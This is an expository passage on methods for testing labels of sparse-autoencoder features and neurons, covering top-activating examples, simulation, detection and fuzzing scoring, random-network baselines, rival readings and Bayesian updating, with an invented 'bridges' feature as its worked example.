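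An experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, bears more directly on the list-based argument because it tested whether people could tell which part of an image matters to a unit. They took photographs that strongly activated the unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a square covered the patch whose loss reduced the activation most, and in the other, it covered the patch whose loss reduced it least. Participants then chose the copy they thought had the higher activation. Those who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, presumably because people can guess that a dog's head matters more than the sky behind it. Those who saw nine of the most activating photographs, synthetic images, or a mixture of the two were right about 67% of the time. Simply choosing the copy in which the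 main object remained visible was right 63% of the time.

Examples help people a good deal in telling which photographs activate a unit, but only slightly in telling which part of a photograph does it. This seriously weakens the assumption that the property a reader notices is the one that makes the feature fire. A dog-face unit and a dog-eye unit will have much the same top photographs, because photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the face too. The square was a crude tool, and many of the units were probably polysemantic, so the experiment may underestimate how much a list can teach people about a cleaner feature.

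### Lists for dictionary features

SAE features should be easier to read from a list than polysemantic neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this idea with a related dictionary-learning method, which derives several directions from a neuron's 300 strongest images. In three experiments, participants shown the top images for one of these directions were better at spotting another image of the same kind than participants shown the original neuron's top images. The advantage was larger in deeper layers.

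This result is weaker evidence than it might seem about whether the features have a clear meaning. The researchers point out that their score measures how visually coherent a set of images is, and that people can group images correctly without understanding why they belong together. The method also built its directions from strongly activating images, so the comparison doesn't cover weak activations.

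Colin and colleagues tested SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired in each photograph. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs. People can therefore learn something about an SAE feature from a short list, at least when they also see where it fires.

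Other participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was a poor guide to how good a description was. DINOv2's features received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but independent participants agreed less about what those features were than they did for any other model. Some features received confident names that didn't fit the images. The researchers measured fit by using a separate model to compare each description with crops from the same nine photographs that the participant had seen. A bad score is strong evidence against a description, because it doesn't fit even the photographs it was based on. But a description that fits those photographs might still not fit the other 98% of the feature's firings.

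The study also assumes that each SAE feature corresponds to a single concept, which an audit would need to establish. All six models process images, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, where a feature's examples are passages that take longer to read and offer more possible patterns to notice.

### What a list establishes, and some cheap repairs

A top-twenty list includes every passage in the dataset above a certain activation. If the twentieth passage has an activation of 7.2, then every passage that activates feature 2,071 more strongly than that mentions a bridge. This rules out the claim that the feature's strong firings are about recipes, at least for this dataset. The list also suggests a hypothesis to test, which is very useful when there are millions of features and no other clue to what most of them do. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisations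 to explore rather than to confirm.

The simplest improvement is to read passages from every level of activation. In the invented example, if the researcher read ten passages from each of the three bands, she would find about ten bridges in the top band, five in the middle and two at the bottom, so she would see that the label becomes unreliable as the activation falls. Pooling the results would give 17 bridges in 30 passages, a precision of 57%, which is too high because most firings are weak. She has to weight each band by the total number of passages in it, which brings the estimate back to about 30%.

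According to *Local vs distributed representations*, when Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in 2023, a member of the team scored 162 of them using samples spread evenly across the activation levels. The SAE features were still rated much more interpretable than the neurons. This is better evidence than any number of consistent top-twenty lists, although only one person did the scoring. Automated scoring of labels can extend the same approach to far more features.

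Researchers should also use several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and keep a separate list for each. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in one dataset with its top ten in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list had a higher activation than every sentence on the other. A merged top ten would then have come entirely from one dataset, and the pattern in the other would have been lost.

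Finally, inputs on which the feature doesn't fire are worth reading, because top-activating examples can't reveal low recall. Feature 2,071 would fire on about three of twenty random passages that mention a bridge, and the other seventeen might show what it misses, such as footbridges or bridges in fiction.

Among the inputs that don't activate a feature, the most informative are those that closely resemble the ones that do. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* gives the example of a supposed banana feature and a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. If the feature fires for both, it isn't specific to bananas, but you can't find that out from a list of bananas. The images with the lowest activations don't help either. In the early layers of the image model in that study, these images look like opposites of the top images, with the colours reversed, for example.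 In later layers the two sets have no obvious relation, and participants in an experiment couldn't learn to predict one from the other.

The study therefore looks for images where some earlier features strongly raise the activation and others lower it just as strongly. For a curve detector, these include photographs with a curve of the right orientation in one place and a curve of the wrong orientation in another. Finding such images requires access to the network's internals, and superposition can produce the same signs of conflict in images unrelated to the feature. A researcher working with text can get part of the benefit by searching for passages about ferries, tunnels and the bridge of someone's nose, then checking whether feature 2,071 stays inactive on them.

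## Testing the label on new inputs

We can test a label by using it to predict how the feature will respond to new passages. If feature 2,071 responds to bridges, it should fire on a passage about a footbridge and stay at zero on one about a ferry. This is a stronger test than rereading the top-activating examples, because whoever wrote the label chose it to fit those examples. The test passages have to be held out, meaning that they played no part in choosing the label.

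Because there are millions of labels to check, researchers usually use language models for this work too. One model, the explainer, writes the label. A second, the judge, reads the label and predicts the feature's activations on new text, and a program compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

### Predicting the activation at every token

Simulation scoring asks for the most detailed prediction. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, with GPT-4 as both explainer and judge. The judge reads the label and a passage, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

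r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the average prediction and the average activation. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the label is "bridges" and the passage is "the bridge and the viaduct". The judge predicts activations of 0, 10, 0, 0, 5 for the five words, but the feature doesn't activate on "viaduct", so the true activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 3 and 2, the numerator is 70, and the denominator is 80. The score is therefore 0.875, so the mistake about viaducts lowers it by only an eighth of the maximum.

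OpenAI reports, in its summary of the same name, that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Even the high scores are less impressive than they look, because each came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*).

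For feature 2,071, the five strong passages would all mention a bridge. A random passage can reveal a bad label only if it mentions a bridge or makes the feature fire. In the invented corpus of 100,000 passages, 97.3% do neither, so the chance that all five random passages are uninformative is 0.973⁵, or 87%. In that case, the label would score close to 1, provided the judge picked out the right words, even though 70% of the feature's firings are unrelated to bridges.

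Huang and colleagues give a similar example with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron does not fire on "2001".

The score also depends on the judge. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than the smaller Llama 3.1 70B.

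### Asking only whether the feature fires

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label is mainly useful for predicting whether the feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore used detection scoring, in which the judge reads the label and a set of whole passages, then says whether the feature fires on each one. This costs at least five times less than simulation, so the same budget covers more passages. When comparing labelling methods, they used 100 passages per feature on which it was silent and 100 on which it fired, with ten from each decile of firing strength.

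One common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

Guessing gives a score of 50%. For feature 2,071, a judge who applied the label "bridges" perfectly would accept 30 of the 100 firing passages and reject about 98 of the 100 silent ones, for a score of 64%. If the tester had drawn the firing passages from the fifty strongest, the judge would have accepted all of them, and the same label for the same feature would have scored 99%.

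Paulo and colleagues found that, for real features, labels written from the top-activating examples were good at excluding passages where the feature didn't fire but missed many of the weaker firings. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more of the firings, but some were too broad to be informative. A test that used only strong firings would not have shown that the first kind of label missed weaker ones.

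A detection test gives a direct estimate of a feature's precision but not of its recall. Of the 100 firing passages, 30 fit the label, so 30% is a fair estimate of precision. Recall within the test is too high because silent passages make up half of the test but 99% of the corpus. The judge accepted 32 passages in all, and the feature fired on 30 of them, or 94%. Scaled up to the corpus, 300 firing passages and about 1,980 silent ones fit the label, so the estimated recall is 300 out of 2,280, or 13%. This estimate depends on just two silent passages that mentioned a bridge. It would have been 23% with one such passage and 9% with three.

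Many researchers treat the label as the detector and the firing as the thing to be detected, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall used here. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, discussed a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature. As this report uses the terms, the label's precision is perfect, because every firing fits it, but its recall is low, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. EleutherAI describes the same label as having high recall and low precision.

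A detection test could easily miss this fault, since few randomly chosen passages where the feature is inactive contain "stop". EleutherAI suggests taking harder negatives from passages that activate features with similar directions, though a tester has to check that the original feature is inactive on them.

Fuzzing tests the label on tokens instead of passages. The tester marks certain words in a passage, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those words. For feature 2,071, a correct version might mark "bridge" in "engineers closed the bridge to lorries", and an incorrect one "lorries". EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature, 50 marked correctly and 20 incorrectly. A judge that accepted every marking would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. This mattered because EleutherAI found that, on individual features, the judge was very bad at spotting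 incorrect markings.

Fuzzing is still useful. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the activations in particular passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection also reveal different faults. The label "the word 'stop'" identifies the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing, but its detection score will fall if the test includes enough ordinary uses of the word.

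### Writing new text from the label

The tests so far use text that already exists. In generation scoring, a model writes new passages from the label, and the tester runs them through the network under study:

generation score = generated passages on which the feature fires / generated passages

If a model writes ten passages about bridges and feature 2,071 fires on six, the score is 60%. This score is a kind of recall, because the test starts from text that fits the label. It is likely to be too high, since the model may write about ten famous suspension bridges and no culverts. The test also can't detect low precision, because it leaves out unrelated text that activates the feature, such as recipes.

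EleutherAI ran this generous test on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, with ten passages per label. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the passages activated the feature. The model that writes the passages may be at fault, or the labels may leave out necessary context.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent version of this test, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. In six layers from three language models, the site's default labels scored between 16% and 38%. Labels written by GPT-5 scored higher in five of the six layers, but still ranged from 19% to 54%.

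One of the failures was a feature labelled as coding syntax and elements of web development. A passage about HTML buttons, written from that label, gave an activation of 0. The system from He et al. produced a much narrower label, about the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a passage written from that label gave an activation of 135.54, above the feature's previous recorded maximum of 80.6.

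This is strong evidence against the first label, but weaker evidence for the second. The successful passage repeats several terms from the label, including a specific file name, so the feature might be responding to any one of them. He and colleagues also trained their system by rewarding labels whose passages activated the feature strongly, so a label can be rewarded for including one powerful trigger even if the rest of it is wrong.

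### How high-scoring labels did on a harder test

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high simulation score means that a label is accurate. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the top 0.6% by score, all with labels that scored at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words and phrases that fit each label. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the label. They checked the results by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

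On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and only 50% of their firings were on examples that fit. These rates are usually called recall and precision, respectively, but the paper swaps the terms and reports a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

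Huang and colleagues summarised each neuron's result with an F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. The average was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they assigned the labels to randomly chosen neurons, so the labels contain real information. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly due to the narrow range of simulation scores, which all lay between 0.8 and 1, but it means that simulation scores don't help in choosing among the best-scoring labels.

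The researchers also tested whether the network used the neurons as the labels suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the values of neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as swapping those of random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words did far better, but hundreds had to be swapped to have much effect, and no single neuron was enough on any task. These results may reflect the choice of neurons as units more than the quality of the labels, and SAE features might give different results.

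Some errors came from vaguely worded labels. More than 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL dataset contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only toppings, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Testers have to decide such cases before looking at the activations, because afterward they could interpret a vague label to fit almost anything.

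Templeton and colleagues allowed for partial fits. They had Claude 3 Opus read text on which a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet fired, and rate the match with the feature's label:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | It is vaguely related, or related only to something far from the firing tokens |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the firing tokens, or related to the text near them |
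| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |

Templeton and colleagues collected about 1,000 ratings for each of four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations all matched the labels well, and the match got worse as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggest that the model might use weak activations to express low confidence or a loose connection, that the SAE might have separated its features imperfectly, that other directions might be interfering, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

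These ratings measure precision, which the researchers call specificity. They chose the four features for their straightforward meanings, so the features don't represent the dictionary as a whole. Recall was harder to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, the team tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active one on average in every example. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to English, but a handful of opening sentences isn't enough to measure recall.

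### Good scores from a network that has learned nothing

Even if a label passes all these tests, the network may not have learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested that inference by applying the same methods to networks with random weights.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest, or used the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. They measured AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect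 one (0.5 for guessing).

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

The random network in the control may get good scores because it scrambles a given word, such as "bridge", in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction that fires on that word. The label "the word 'bridge'" would then be correct and would deserve a high score.

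Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "bridge" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has 2 bits. Features from the random networks tended to have low entropy at every depth. In the trained network, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there responded to something more abstract than single words.

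So a high average score is not evidence that the features came from training, let alone that the network computes anything useful with them. A random Pythia model predicts text very badly, whatever its features respond to. Of the five claims about feature 2,071, good scores may support the ones about when it fires, but not the claim that the network uses it as information about bridges.

The result doesn't show that the labels are false. It also doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that. The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer network. An earlier study of chess models also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from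 trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, which are already in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Rare features and the ranking test

A label can also score well when it has hardly been tested. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The explainer labels it only "Socrates". If a tester draws 200 tokens at random, there is a 98% chance that the feature fires on none of them. If it fires on none, a judge who always answers "does not fire" will be right every time, and so will a judge using the incomplete label or almost any other label.

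Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by including 100 passages that make the feature fire. But their judge still gives only yes-or-no answers, so a label could be wrong about what makes the feature fire strongly without scoring lower.

To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide inputs into low, medium and high activation, with boundaries based on the feature's own distribution. The judge reads the label and one input from each group, without being told which is which, and ranks the three by how strongly the feature should fire. The score is the share of trios ranked in the right order. There are six possible orders, so guessing gives about 17%. A label that always identified the strongest input but didn't help rank the other two would score 50%.

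The ranking test was checked on 80 synthetic features whose right labels were known. Each feature was also given a wrong label that swapped its high and medium activations without changing when it fired. The ranking test scored the right label higher for all 80 features. A version that predicts activation on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests were bound to do poorly because the wrong labels were designed to differ from the right ones only in activation strength. The experiment shows that ranking catches an error that yes-or-no tests miss, but it doesn't show that ranking is better overall.

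Zhang and Wang then applied the test to more than 600 real SAEs, sampling over 28,000 features. They divided each dictionary into quarters by each feature's share of the total activation. Labels for the top quarter scored 61.8% on average, and labels for the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small, but it persisted in several checks, and the lower-scoring labels belong to the features that contribute most to the reconstruction. Both averages are far above chance, but closer to the 50% that a label could get by picking out only the strongest input.

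A low ranking score doesn't always mean a label is wrong. A feature might respond only to the word "bridge", but fire more strongly at the start of a sentence. The label "the word 'bridge'" would correctly describe when the feature fires but wouldn't help rank those firings by strength.

### A minimum protocol

For feature 2,071, a basic test of the label "bridges" could go as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a bridge before looking at any activations. Viaducts, footbridges and the bridge of a ship all need a ruling. Then collect held-out passages, including some from the kind of text on which people will use the feature. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring labels may fail on unfamiliar text, because they only describe a correlation.

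2. To measure precision, draw 100 firings at random from the whole activation range and count how many fit. If 30 do, the precision is probably between 22% and 40%. Report the result for strong and weak firings too, since a feature that is reliable above a certain activation may still be useful.

3. To measure recall, find 100 passages that fit the label without using the feature to find them. Only 2% of the corpus mentions a bridge, so a judge would have to read about 5,000 random passages. If the feature fires on 15 of the 100, its recall is probably between 9% and 23%. Searching for the word "bridge" would be quicker, but would miss passages that describe a bridge without naming it.

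4. Add near misses, such as passages about ferries, and report how often the feature fires on them. When Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in computer code, they tried it on a misspelling in ordinary prose, where it stayed silent. These passages don't belong in the precision estimate, because the tester picked them to be difficult. They are most useful when they separate the label from a specific rival.

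5. Compare the results with chance, which for a feature that fired at random would mean a precision of 2% and a recall of 1%. Other features' labels, scored on the same passages, show how much credit the judge gives to a label that doesn't belong. If the claim is that the network learned about bridges, the tester should also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the network and see whether it contains a feature that does just as well.

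6. Read a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, and report precision and recall separately. Feature 2,071 has an F1 score of 0.20, and so would a feature with 15% precision and 30% recall. An auditor who used the second feature as an alarm would catch twice as many bridges, but a larger share of the alarms would be false.

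## Ruling out rival readings

A label can score well on held-out passages and still be wrong, because a different label might have scored just as well on the same passages. Most text about bridges contains the word "bridge", concerns a large structure and mentions something to cross. If feature 2,071 responds to any one of these, the label "bridges" will predict fairly well when it fires.

The eliminative argument deals with this by listing the possible readings and rejecting all but one:

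1. The content of the feature is H1, H2, … or Hn.
2. H2 to Hn are all false.
3. Therefore, the content of the feature is H1.

Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. The problem is mostly with the first premise, that the list is complete. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, calls such a list "supposedly exhaustive". If the true reading isn't on it, a researcher can reject H2 to Hn for excellent reasons and still accept a false H1. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the familiar worry that the method only moves the problem to constructing the list.

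The rival readings should also include the possibility that the feature stands for nothing in particular. Random directions in BERT also have lists of top-activating examples that people can interpret, so a researcher who begins by asking what a feature represents has already left out a serious possibility. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise the field for not stating concrete null and alternative outcomes, meaning what an experiment should find if the proposed reading is false and if it is true.

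### Readings nobody has thought of

The first premise faces what the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he draws his evidence from the history of science. Physicists went from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, Stanford argues, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had thought of yet. Scientists have "repeatedly failed to exhaust the space of fundamentally distinct theoretical possibilities", and he infers that they are probably still failing.

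Rivals that nobody has considered can be a problem even if they are testable. Stanford (2001) argues in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* that they only need to fit the existing evidence equally well, provided that this keeps happening. An overlooked reading of feature 2,071 might lead to a different prediction about the next passage, but a researcher who hasn't thought of that reading has no reason to write the passage.

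The physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point about experiments on light. Refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles would prove that light is a wave only if those were the only two possibilities. Unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, two hypotheses in physics usually leave room for a third, and so do two readings of a feature.

Feature labels have a poor record of their own, though a pattern from the history of fundamental physics may not apply to something so modest. The patterns for BERT's neuron 221 differed so much between collections of text that nobody reading one collection would have guessed the patterns in the others.

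Philip Kitcher and others have responded to a related worry, that a theory may have rivals that fit all possible evidence, by asking to see such a rival before they give up the theory. That seems reasonable for a theory that thousands of people have tried to replace. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of a missed rival depends on factors such as the structure of the scientific community and how long the theory has existed. By that standard, the label "curve detector", which researchers spent years trying to refute, deserves much more trust than a label that a language model wrote in a few seconds for one of 34 million features.

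The second premise can fail too. Frost-Arnold points out that scientists have often considered the right theory and rejected it. Ptolemy considered whether the Earth rotates daily but dismissed the idea because it seemed inconsistent with how things move on the ground. Many eighteenth-century scientists rejected the idea that heat is the motion of particles because heat can cross a vacuum, which contains no particles. A researcher might likewise reject the correct reading of a feature because of one badly written test passage.

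### The usual rivals

Keeping a list of common rival readings of features makes it harder to overlook the correct one. The same kinds of rivals recur, and each kind can be checked with a different test.

| Kind of rival | Example for feature 2,071 | Passage that separates it from "bridges" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated property | Rivers | A river with no bridge |
| Particular word | The English word "bridge" | A viaduct that the passage never calls a bridge |
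| Broader category | Large structures | A dam |
| Narrower category | Suspension bridges | A stone arch bridge |
| Disjunction | Bridges or ferries | A ferry |
| Likely next word | Contexts where the model expects "over" | "There was a rainbow", where "over" is also likely |

The passages that activate the feature most strongly already count against some of these readings. One of the twenty describes a stone bridge of three arches, so the feature doesn't respond only to suspension bridges. The feature might instead predict one particular next word, since a language model's activations have to support its predictions as well as record what it has read. This is unlikely, because the words after "bridge" in the four passages quoted earlier are "sways", "to", "before" and "of". But the model may have expected other words, so the researcher should check its predictions directly.

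A feature may respond only to a particular word rather than to what the word means. This is a serious rival reading for almost any feature in a language model, since even networks with random weights yield features that respond to single words. Translation is a good test if it changes the word. A French sentence that uses "pont" tests the label "bridges" well, but a French sentence that keeps the name "Golden Gate" does little to show that a feature responds to more than the name.

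Disjunctive readings are the hardest to rule out, because a researcher can account for any stray firing by adding another "or" (the disjunction problem). Someone could propose that feature 2,071 represents bridges in every passage tested so far and otters in all the others. Stanford compares such recipes with Descartes's evil deceiver. They cast doubt on every claim equally, so they give no special reason to doubt that the feature represents bridges.

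Less outlandish disjunctions need a rule for deciding when an extra "or" is worth having. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adapt one from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score.

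Suppose feature 2,071 fires on some passages about sourdough. The label "bridges" gives each of these firings a probability of 1%, and "bridges or sourdough" gives it 50%. Each firing favors the longer label by log₂(0.50 / 0.01), or about 5.6 bits. If the extra words add 12 bits of complexity, two firings (11.3 bits) don't justify them, but three (16.9 bits) do. The number of firings needed depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently. A short English label may describe something complicated for the network to compute.

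### What two silences are worth

Most tests that count against a reading make it less probable without eliminating it. To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, you multiply each reading's probability before the test by the chance of the result if that reading is true, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

A second invented feature has top twenty passages that all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Before testing it, a researcher gives a probability of 0.40 to "the Golden Gate Bridge", 0.25 to "San Francisco landmarks", 0.25 to "suspension bridges", and 0.10 to readings she hasn't thought of that would predict the same list equally well. The bridge is both a San Francisco landmark and a suspension bridge, so the three named readings also predict the list equally well. Twenty more passages about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore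 leave the probabilities unchanged.

She then tests the feature on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge and one about Alcatraz, the former prison island in San Francisco Bay. The feature does not activate on either.

| Reading | Before | Chance of silence on Brooklyn Bridge | Chance of silence on Alcatraz | Product of the three | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.361 | 83% |
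| San Francisco landmarks | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 5% |
| Suspension bridges | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.024 | 5% |
| Something unconsidered | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 6% |

Two well-chosen passages have therefore ruled out rival readings that no number of Golden Gate passages could rule out. But the values of 0.50 in the last row are arbitrary, because nobody can work out what an unknown reading predicts. Suppose the unconsidered reading predicts the feature's silence on both passages as well as the first reading does. The Golden Gate Bridge reading then gets only 72%, and the unconsidered reading rises from 10% to 18%. It gains because the passages ruled out other readings, even though neither passage was chosen to test it.

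More tests like these wouldn't solve the problem. If they eliminated the two named rivals completely, the probability of the first reading would reach 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%, and would stay there as long as the unconsidered reading made the same predictions. To raise it further, someone has to think of the missing reading, which might be "Art Deco structures", since the bridge has Art Deco towers. A single passage about the Chrysler Building in New York, which is also Art Deco, would test that reading.

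A team could estimate the starting value, set here at 0.10, from a track record. It would list rival readings for a hundred features, study the features much more closely, and count how often the best reading was missing from the list. McCoy (2021) argues in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* that philosophers have usually defended eliminative reasoning with too narrow a conception of evidence. A track record like this might count as evidence in a broader sense.

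The calculation also assumes that the feature is reliable. If a feature for suspension bridges fires on 90% of the passages that fit, it has a 10% chance of staying silent on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge. But feature 2,071 fires on only 15% of passages about bridges. If the Golden Gate feature missed as many, the 0.10s in the table would become 0.85s, and the two silences would raise the first reading from 40% to only 46%. She would then need about twenty silences on independent Brooklyn Bridge passages to get as much evidence against "suspension bridges" as one silence from a reliable feature provides. Firing is more informative, because a feature that fires strongly on a single dam is evidence against "bridges" however many bridge passages it misses.

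The real Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires weakly on both kinds of passage, so anyone repeating the calculation for it would first have to set a threshold below which the feature counts as inactive.

### Cats, cars and neuron 4e:55

Neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Goh and colleagues say that it isn't responding to something cats and cars have in common. Their evidence is feature visualisation. The images they synthesised to excite the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no subtle shared property.

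The most obvious property that cat faces and the fronts of cars share is a face-like layout, with two bright round things on either side of a patterned middle. The best evidence against this reading is that the neuron also responds to cat legs, which don't have that layout. The fur and whiskers in the synthesized images are further evidence against it, because the synthesis keeps changes that raise the activation, and fur should do little for a neuron that responds only to the layout.

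However, the claim rules out every property that cats and cars might share, including properties that have no name, while the pictures can only rule out a property that someone would have noticed in them. The pictures can also mislead, as Leavitt and Morcos explain with an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to images of random static, the synthesised "best" image for it may be a plain grey square, because grey is the average value of every pixel and so the single most probable image. The picture would then suggest that the neuron detects grey squares, even though real static never looks like that. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each about one unit away from the average, static lies about √50,176 = 224 units away from plain grey.

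A more direct test would present the parts separately. If 4e:55 fires for a single cat's eye and for a bare car bonnet, a shared layout can't be the explanation. If it also fires for two shiny discs with a grid between them, a shared layout could again be the explanation. Olah and colleagues' claim is probably right, but one kind of evidence is weak support for it.

The researchers had far more evidence for the curve detectors in the same network. Rival readings include that these neurons detect circles, spirals, straight lines or sharp corners. The neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one of the neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started, although the photograph still showed the same object. The researchers give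 seven separate arguments for the label, but they concede that some other, rare stimulus might also make these neurons fire.

### Frequency contrast or object boundary

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that fire when one side of a small patch has fine detail (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). In photographs, this contrast usually coincides with the edge of an object, so a strong rival reading is that the neurons detect object boundaries. For example, when a hummingbird's head feathers are in sharp focus against a blurred background, the detail stops at the edge of the bird.

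In some of the photographs that activate the neurons most strongly, the level of detail changes without one object ending and another beginning. The neurons fire where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark. The researchers conclude that these neurons are not boundary detectors.

They also drew artificial patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and varied the pattern's angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The patterns depict no objects, so an object's boundary isn't necessary to make the neurons fire. The reverse case, a boundary between two equally smooth objects of different colours, would also have been worth testing. If the neurons don't fire there, a boundary isn't sufficient either.

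This is good evidence about what makes the neurons fire, but it doesn't establish what they represent. The next layer mainly uses them to help detect boundaries. Of the twenty neurons there most strongly connected to them, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. Many neurons in that layer also respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense if they only detect that something ends there.

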